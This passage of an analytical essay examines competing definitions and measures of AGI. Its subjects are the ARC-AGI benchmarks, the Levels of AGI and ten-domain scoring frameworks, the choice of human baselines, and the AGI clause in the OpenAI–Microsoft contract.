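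ARC Prize had been more willing to draw conclusions from low scores than from high ones. While developing the benchmark, it wrote that interactive games showed how far machines were behind people, and added, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This is consistent, because if an AGI must be able to learn whatever people can learn, a machine that fails at these games is not an AGI, while success shows only that it has met one of many requirements.

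Under Chollet's rule, which rests on the same reasoning, AGI has arrived when we can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. A single such task shows that AGI has not arrived, but repeated failure to find one cannot prove that it has.

Many scientific claims cover more cases than anyone can check. Physicists are confident that all copper conducts electricity because they have tested it so often. A failed search for tasks could also count as evidence if its terms were fixed beforehand. For example, ten independent teams might have six months to find a task that at least eight in ten untrained people can do and the machine can't.

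Those terms would affect the answer. If "easy" means eight in ten people succeed, only one of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3 is easy. The searchers would also have to agree on a harness. The semi-private games no longer show a gap between Astra and the human baseline with the Provider Adapter, but they still do with the Standard harness, so Chollet's rule gives two answers for the same model and games.

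The rule also makes the gap look larger than a general comparison would. ARC Prize designs its benchmarks to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as Chollet and colleagues put it, so a very low score at launch partly reflects the choice of tasks. The rule ignores tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Few people could solve any of these problems, but under Chollet's rule this score brings Astra no closer to AGI.

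ARC-AGI-3 uses tasks that ordinary people can do, but this did not make it last longer than FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose problems most mathematicians cannot solve. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, according to the news outlet QbitAI, and reached 97.6% 14 months later. (Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected the problem set in between.) ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result in 2024. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 reached 90% about 16 months after its release, and ARC-AGI-3 took just over five months to reach 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

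ARC Prize describes the gap it measures as "definitionally a moving target" and releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. For the next version, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people can't do AI research, so such a benchmark would no longer consist of tasks that are easy for humans. A machine's failure at it would therefore not count against AGI under Chollet's rule.

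## Scoring machines against human abilities: Levels of AGI and the ten-domain definition

The ARC-AGI games test a narrow set of abilities, so even a perfect score doesn't show what else a machine can do. Two papers have tried to cover the whole range of human mental abilities. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human ability into ten domains and defines AGI as a score of 100% across them. By its scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 57%.

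### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for AI progress, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Their framework separates performance, which is how a system compares with people on a given task, from generality, which is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

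*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the levels. A general system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, Expert at the 90th percentile, Virtuoso at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. Emerging comes below Competent. The same grades apply to narrow systems, so AlphaGo, which plays Go superbly but does nothing else, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

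Because the two axes are separate, one system can receive two grades. Suppose a chatbot matches the median skilled adult on 30 of 100 tasks and does the other 70 badly. It is Competent within a narrow range but only Emerging as a general system. This may be why later accounts of the framework differ. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it places the systems of about 2024 at "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues called current systems Competent narrow AI and said they had not reached any level of genuine AGI. Whether Emerging AGI, the lowest grade, counts as AGI is partly a question of naming.

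A third axis, autonomy, describes how people and the system work together. It doesn't affect the grade, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains, so a system that only gives advice could still be AGI. Physical skills make a system more general, but Morris and colleagues don't require them.

"Levels of AGI" also judges systems by what they do, regardless of how they do it. A tester can therefore grade a commercial model without knowing its inner workings, which companies often keep secret. But a lookup table could in principle earn a high grade, just as it could pass the Turing test. This matters to anyone who wants to predict how a system will handle tasks outside the test, though hardly to someone who needs only the tested ones.

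### The missing list of tasks

Nobody can check whether a system reaches a level on "most tasks" without a list of tasks, and *Levels of AGI* does not provide one. Todd complains in *Do we already have AGI?* that *Levels of AGI* refers vaguely to "a wide range".

How the tasks are divided can change a system's grade. If a list has 60 writing tasks and 40 tasks that involve managing people, a system that reaches the median skilled adult on 54 of the writing tasks and none of the others is Competent on most tasks, with 54 out of 100. Someone might then decide that the list splits writing too finely and merge those tasks into pairs. If the system passes 27 of the 30 merged tasks and still fails the other 40, it has passed 27 out of 70, or 39%. It loses its grade although its abilities haven't changed.

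*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. With more degrees, a small change in the number of tasks would affect a system's rating less, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one task.

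*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which develops some of the systems to be graded.

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg proposed a way to measure AI systems against people (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides the mind into ten faculties. A system and a large sample of people would take the same private tests, and the team would report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. An independent party would audit the tests and the results. The paper profiles three imaginary systems but reports no results for real ones, and it identifies large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (knowing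 and controlling one's own thinking). More than two years after *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind still lacked the tests it needed to place a system on that scale with confidence.

### Ten domains and 100 points

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of mental skills. Unlike *Levels of AGI*, their paper specifies which abilities to test, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory over decades using factor analysis, which finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has Spearman's g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-authored the AGI definition.

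McGrew's own list of broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has 16 entries. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They gave each of their ten domains 10 points:

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
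| General knowledge | Get the top grade in US school exams in physics or history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
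| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in 60 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy place | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most points depend on reaching a fixed mark. In science, for example, a top grade in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns one point, and top grades in two earn the full two. The pattern puzzles come from two private sets, each given in words and in pictures. In either form, a system gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. To test long-term memory storage, the tester presents the material, opens a new session and asks about it there, with tools such as internet search switched off.

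The definition lists tasks with examples and lets testers use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. But it also leaves room for judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that different people may score the same system differently.

GPT-5's abilities are uneven, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. As of August 2026, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no official score shows how far this unevenness has changed since.

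Recent ARC-AGI results would not change the total score much. Hendrycks and colleagues link their four points for finding patterns to the ARC puzzles. They link one other point, for adapting when a hidden rule changes, to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 missed two of the pattern points and the adaptation point. GPT-6 Astra would gain one point out of 100 if its skill at ARC-AGI-3 carried over to the card-sorting test they use for adaptation.

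### One total from ten scores

A machine that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage would score 90% overall under the arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use. Under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, the same machine would score 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero.

As an employee, this machine could draft a contract and check the accounts, but in each new session it would have forgotten its clients and every correction to its work. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case, writing that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a form of "amnesia". They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

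Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total itself should change, because the arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores the most of the three. With just two domains, at 90% and 10%, the three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. His 58% starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

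He is right that a plain average can hide a total failure, but his numbers look more exact than they are. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although one of its scores is zero. He gets this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which he suggests treating as the smallest competence a test could detect. The tests give no reason to prefer his replacement value to one a million times smaller, which would have reduced the 16% to about 4%.

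Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten domains measure different things. Other models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year, which is little evidence that their coherence had also reached 90%.

The geometric mean is also too sensitive to a domain's first gain above zero. If GPT-5 passed one more memory test, such as recalling a story in a later session, the arithmetic mean of its published scores would rise from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%. Passing every other test in that domain would then raise the geometric mean only to 61%.

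The result also depends on how the domains are divided. In McGrew's list of 16, storing and retrieving long-term memories count as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also combined them, GPT-5's scores of 0% and 40% would have averaged 20%, and no domain would have been at zero. Across the resulting nine domains, the geometric mean would have been 54% instead of 0%, while the arithmetic mean would have risen by only four points, to 61%.

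Another option is to avoid averaging. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that a system reach a level only if it passes a separate threshold for every family of tests, with each family scored by the system's worst result in it. A machine without long-term memory would fail however good it was at mathematics. But someone still has to set each threshold, and a system that improved at everything except its weakest ability would show no progress.

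The choice of average affects claims about how far away AGI is, but not the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, and all these averages agree at that point. A total of 57% is a little over half the points, but the remaining ones may be much harder to get. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, none of them in speed or the two long-term memory domains. Anyone who extends the trend in the total is assuming that progress in those three domains is about to begin.

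The total also depends on the weights. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more than 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the weights equal because the connection may not hold for AI systems, and they call this choice "agnosticism". But equal weights are also a judgement about importance, because they make ten tests of speed worth as much as all the tests of reasoning. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

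### Whether human abilities are the right map for machines

Their doubt about reasoning applies to the whole list of domains. Human test scores fall into groups because, for example, two tests draw on the same schooling or the same part of the brain. A model's strengths depend on its training data and the form in which it receives information, so they may not fall into the same groups.

GPT-5's results for hearing suggest that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. It got all four points for transcribing speech, two of them for noisy recordings, but none for handling the sounds inside words, which includes deciding whether two invented words rhyme. A person who can follow a conversation in a noisy pub can usually tell whether two words rhyme. A psychologist could therefore learn something about a person's ability to recognize rhymes by testing how well they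 follow speech, but the same inference would have been wrong for GPT-5.

One model's profile can't show how machine abilities group together, so many models have to be compared. But Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, which found that AI systems' capabilities are highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. A common factor across models might therefore reflect differences in computing power. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of it would better test whether the human ability groups apply to machines.

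Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that the areas covered by AI textbooks, such as reasoning, learning and perception, roughly match abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This match gives the approach some support, but it is not independent evidence about machines, because researchers divided their field partly by thinking about what people can do.

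A better reply is that the ten domains can serve as a checklist of things that well-educated people can do, whether or not machine abilities group as human ones do. A machine that can't remember yesterday's conversation lacks an ability that such people have, so it falls short of the definition.

Scoring machines against human abilities is less helpful when a machine passes a test than when it fails. As with the bar exam, a good result on a few tests is a sign of wider ability in people, but researchers still have to show that the same is true of machines. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by testing narrow abilities separately, and they usually treat a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties and say that researchers still have to show how each one relates to performance in the real world.

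Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but theirs are different: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning and self-control, problem solving and social cognition. The list has no separate entry for mathematics, one of GPT-5's two best domains. It also leaves out speed, one of GPT-5's worst, which they would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Two groups that both started from research on the human mind have therefore produced different scorecards. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point, and accept that some parts of human thinking may be irrelevant to machines and that machines have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance by laser.

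The two groups also differ over what counts as part of the machine, the main issue in the dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 harness. Hendrycks and colleagues call methods that cover up a weakness "capability contortions". An example is feeding a model a huge amount of text at every session because it can't store what it learned in the last one. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They admit that this can spoil a test, since the answers of a system that looks up historical events on the internet no longer show what it remembers. They would therefore give the human participants the same tools. A system that keeps its own written notes between sessions might get points for long-term memory under Burnell and colleagues' approach but not under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

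### Which humans

Any comparison with people needs a reference group, and the choice of group can reverse the result. Suppose a system translates a legal contract from English into Finnish and a panel scores the translation 80 out of 100. The table compares that score with three possible baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | The system is |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult worldwide | 0 | far above human level |
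| Median professional translator of Finnish contracts | 80 | at human level |
| Best such translator | 97 | below human level |

*Levels of AGI* compares systems with skilled adults, which rules out the median adult here, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. The system is at the 50th percentile of professional translators, so its performance is rated Competent. If "skilled" includes everyone who has studied Finnish for two years, the same translation might reach the 90th percentile and be rated Expert.

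The strictest baseline causes a different problem when it covers many fields. The best translator, the best surgeon and the best mathematician are different people, so a machine that had to beat all of them would be held to a standard that no one person meets. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists one such definition, which requires AGI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Hendrycks and colleagues reject this standard and use a single well-educated adult as their baseline, not the combined knowledge of all such adults.

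The tests don't all compare a system with that one person, though. The top grade in the school exams often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take them. Full marks on the pattern puzzles require a score at the 90th percentile of a human population. The fluency tests, such as listing uses for a pencil, require only the level of a typical well-educated adult. For factual accuracy, a system must give false answers less than 5% of the time on a set of questions, and the paper cites no human result for that limit. The paper also notes that some of its examples centre on the United States, so an educated Finn might do worse than an equally educated American.

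Together, these requirements are harder to meet than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Each of the ten speed tests requires at least the average performance of such adults, so roughly half of them would fall short on any one test. If the ten results were unrelated, only about one in 1,000 would pass them all. The true share must be higher, because people who are quick at one test tend to be quick at others, but it can't be much more than half, and speed is only one of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. They don't report a total for any actual person. If most well-educated adults would score below 100%, a machine could match a typical one in every domain and still fail the definition.

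Burnell and colleagues report where a system ranks among the people tested instead of setting a single pass mark. Their sample would represent adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. A reader could then apply any threshold, from the median to the 99th percentile. This is more informative than one verdict, but it needs the same care with averages. They write that a system above the median in all ten faculties matches the abilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but many people are below the median in most faculties and well above it in one or two, and the system would not match them in those. The share of people it matches in all ten could therefore be far less than half.

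A full set of percentiles also can't determine which threshold should count as AGI. A law firm that wants to replace its translators needs to know how the system compares with professionals, while a family that can't afford a translator may only need it to translate better than they can. Both could accept the same score of 80 points and disagree about whether the machine had reached human level.

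## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract: AGI defined by profit and by panel

OpenAI defines AGI by the work machines can do, without listing mental abilities. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 the company put nearly the same words into a contract with Microsoft, which gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences. The companies later added a profit condition, according to press reports, and then a panel of experts. In April 2026 they announced new terms that do not mention AGI.

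### Most economically valuable work

The charter's definition, like Gubrud's, does not require anyone to say what intelligence is. But people have to decide what several of its words mean before they can apply it.

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to "outperform" humans, so a machine exactly as good as people at every job would not qualify. It would qualify under the looser version of OpenAI's definition in Fortune (2025), a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. That version also leaves out physical work such as building and cooking, which the charter does not exclude. The charter also does not specify whether outperforming people means doing better work or cheaper work. For example, a program might make twice as many mistakes in a tax return as an accountant but cost a hundredth as much.

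"Most" depends on what one counts. Suppose the only paid work in an economy is programming and care, and a machine outperforms people at programming but can't look after anyone.

| Work | Hours per week | Wage per hour | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Care | 60 | $20 | $1,200 |

The machine outperforms people at 40% of the work measured by hours and 73% measured by wages, so it is AGI only when work is measured by wages. In a country where programmers also earn $20 an hour, it would not be AGI by either measure. Parents are not paid to care for their own children, so that care is not counted, although the same care from a paid nanny is.

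Prices also change once machines start doing the work. If competition between programming machines cuts the price from $80 an hour to $5, programming falls to $200 out of $1,400, or 14% of the total. The machine would no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work, although it programs as well as before. Fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a certain date, as economists do to correct for inflation, could avoid this, but the result would depend on the date chosen. In 1800 most people worked on the land, so driverless tractors and harvesters would cover a large part of a list from that year. A list from 2018 would leave out any kind of work invented since.

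OpenAI has also used other definitions. An older page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and OpenAI (2025) described it in an April 2025 court filing as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". Neither phrase mentions work or its value.

### How the term acquired legal force

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI said in the announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft was therefore paying only for technology developed before AGI. The purpose of this limit was to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder.

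The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems". A thousand specialised programs that together outperformed people at most jobs could arguably meet the charter's definition, but they would meet the contract's only if they were counted as one system. This difference could matter if progress comes from specialised systems, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect.

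In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences would cover earlier technology but not the AGI system. OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but the board had no published procedure for applying that definition.

An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology to itself, while a late one would have favoured Microsoft. OpenAI's safeguard was that most directors held no equity in the company and the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that leaving such a question to a board was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with it. Before the end of that month,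 a struggle over the chief executive, Sam Altman, had removed five of the six directors from the board. A decision about AGI could have depended on whether it was made before or after that struggle.

Declaring AGI would also have hurt OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. The right to declare it was probably more useful as a threat than if exercised. Fortune describes it as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and says Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

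### The $100 billion condition

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a financial condition for AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, the companies would treat AGI as achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The words "only when" make $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, though many people took it to be the companies' whole definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to a definition like the charter's. On that account, a company that earned $100 billion from a simple program would not have AGI, and a machine that could do every job might not count either if it earned nothing.

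The condition makes more sense as a way to protect investors than as a description of a machine. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and a declaration of AGI could cut Microsoft off from later technology. The condition stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI until its systems could generate the returns it had promised investors. This made a late declaration more likely, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

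The reported wording refers to the ability to generate profits. Accountants could check the condition if the profits had to be earned first, but if the ability to earn them was enough, someone had to forecast what the systems could earn. OpenAI would have had a reason to forecast higher profits than Microsoft did.

Evidence from the Musk trial shows how such a threshold can move. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that this target appeared in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. According to California Insider, the amount was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, as well as with inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. It is not clear whether the AGI condition used the same figure. If it did, four annual increases would have raised the threshold to about $191 billion before inflation. A system able to earn $100 billion would then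 have met the condition at the start but not four years later, even if its abilities had stayed the same.

### An expert panel and its disappearance

The companies revised the agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement did not name the experts or specify a test for them to apply. It also did not provide for the panel to act before OpenAI made a declaration, so Microsoft could not use the panel to force a ruling on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

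The choice of panelists could have largely decided the result. Experts who agreed with Gubrud might have accepted a system that experts who agreed with Voss would reject because it could not learn. Being independent of both companies would not have made the experts agree on what AGI means.

The revision also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. But Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on AGI, so OpenAI gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

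Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts the revenue share at about 20%. At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $2 billion on $10 billion of revenue. If AGI ended that payment, the money would stay in OpenAI, and Microsoft would still indirectly own about $540 million of it through its stake. Microsoft would therefore lose about $1.46 billion, ignoring taxes.

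Amazon may have agreed to a similar condition. In February 2026 The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, said it could not verify the report. GeekWire found that Amazon's later filing leaves out the milestone, and the suggestion that it involves AGI is speculation. If the milestone does involve AGI, declaring AGI could bring OpenAI money from Amazon as well as end its payments to Microsoft.

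On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its new funding, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they changed the deal again. Under the terms published on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

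Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Under the published terms, nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and neither company gains from an early or late declaration. According to The Decoder, the immediate cause of the new deal was a dispute about cloud computing. OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft was concerned that this would break their contract.

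The court in the Musk case did not need a definition of AGI either. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury "this isn't a technical case". The question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and she barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

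### The case for economic definitions

Despite this history, there are good reasons to define AGI by economic results. Workers want to know whether employers will still need them, and investors want to know what the systems will earn. Wages and invoices also exist independently of any AI test. A client who pays for a building plan has a strong reason to check that it works, whereas a judge in a Turing test loses nothing by being fooled.

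Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a measure of this kind. According to Reuters, he dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. National statistics offices could check this without examining any machines. But growth also depends on other things. An economy can grow by 10% as it recovers from a war. A machine that could do most jobs might not produce such growth for years if there were too few chips to run it on.

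A more direct approach is to give AI systems paid work and check the results, as two projects did in the autumn of 2025. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%.

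The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architectural plans and animated videos. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best system at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Both benchmarks measured economically valuable work, but their first results differed by a factor of almost 20. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and usually require a document. The freelance projects took people almost 29 hours on average and often required several kinds of file that had to work together. These figures are now old, but the gap shows why "most economically valuable work" needs a list of tasks, just as "most tasks" does in *Levels of AGI*.

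### One system in two markets

Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do, because it also depends on prices, competition and the law. Suppose a system prepares tax returns as well as an accountant, at a cost of $20 each. In one country it has no rival, and its owner sells 10 million returns at $100 each, for a profit of $800 million. In another country, a rival offers an equally good system and the price falls to $22. The owner again sells 10 million returns but makes a profit of only $20 million.

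If the criterion were a profit of $500 million in a country, the system would meet it in the first country and fail it in the second. A law could have the same effect. If the second country required a licensed accountant to check and sign every return, most of the fee might go to the accountants.

A $100 billion threshold has the same weakness. If several companies built machines that could do every job better than people, competition might push prices close to the cost of running them. All of those companies would have AGI in the charter's sense, but possibly none would earn $100 billion from it. A company with a monopoly on a less capable system might easily earn that much.

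Measuring the share of work a system can do, as the Remote Labor Index tries to, removes the effect of competition on profit, but other difficulties remain. Reuters asks whether anyone can measure performance without using a system in the real world, or when legal or ethical concerns slow its use. For example, a hospital may not be allowed to let a machine diagnose patients. Researchers could test the machine on old medical records, but they would have to show that success on the records predicts success with patients. An economic definition would again depend on construct validity, which it had seemed to avoid.

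### Contracts and laws that avoid the question

Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay investors to take on part of the risk of a disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their agreement covered. Later bonds increasingly used triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a given place. Wind speed is an imperfect guide to damage, since a storm can destroy a town without passing over the instrument, but both parties can read the number. The dates and the payment cap in the April 2026 agreement work the same way.

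Drug companies often tie merger payments to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. This looks more like the expert panel, because specialists make the decision. But the agency existed before the merger and applies the same rules to many other drugs, while the AGI panel would have had a single question to decide and no earlier cases to follow.

Legislators can also regulate advanced AI without defining AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks." They do not have to match people. That range is as vague as the one Todd complained about in *Levels of AGI*, but the Act sets a numerical threshold for the most powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took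 more than 10^25 calculations.

Under the October 2025 contract, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would also be subject to thresholds on computing power. A company can count the calculations in a training run far more easily than it can show that a machine outperforms people at most jobs. But a developer with a better training method could build an equally capable model with fewer calculations and stay below the threshold.

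## Announcements that AGI has arrived, from 2023 to GPT-6 Astra

In 2023 two researchers claimed that AGI already existed, and in February 2026 four academics argued in the journal Nature that AI systems were generally intelligent. Both claims came with definitions that other people could check. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached AGI, but his claim came with no such definition. Since the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI can declare AGI without affecting its published terms with Microsoft.

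### Generality without a high level of ability

In late September 2023, Sam Altman announced that "AGI has been achieved internally" and took it back a few hours later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, wrote in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that it might have been a joke. Soon afterwards Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the claim in earnest.

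*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argued that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, and use dozens of languages. They could also learn a new task from the user's instructions. For example, a user could define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow", and ask for more.

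In their account, this last ability separates general systems from narrow ones, because a general system can do tasks its engineers never imagined as well as those they trained it for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the leading models performed "competently" at nearly any information task that people can do, that can be posed and answered in words, and that someone can score.

Agüera y Arcas has since stressed that generality and ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate (Musser, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). On this view, AGI arrived with the first large language models, and later models are only more capable.

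However, the two dimensions are hard to separate. Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 on each of 50 tasks. It is competent at all 50 if competence requires 25 points, but at none if it requires 40. Measuring breadth therefore requires first choosing a minimum level of performance, as *Levels of AGI* does with its target threshold.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig question sharp thresholds, citing research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on models that seem to acquire arithmetic suddenly as they grow. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, and its errors are independent, the share of five-digit answers it gets entirely right rises from 3% to 59%. Giving partial credit for correct digits would show steady improvement. But if ability grows this smoothly, the point at which a model counts as "competent" is also a matter of choice.

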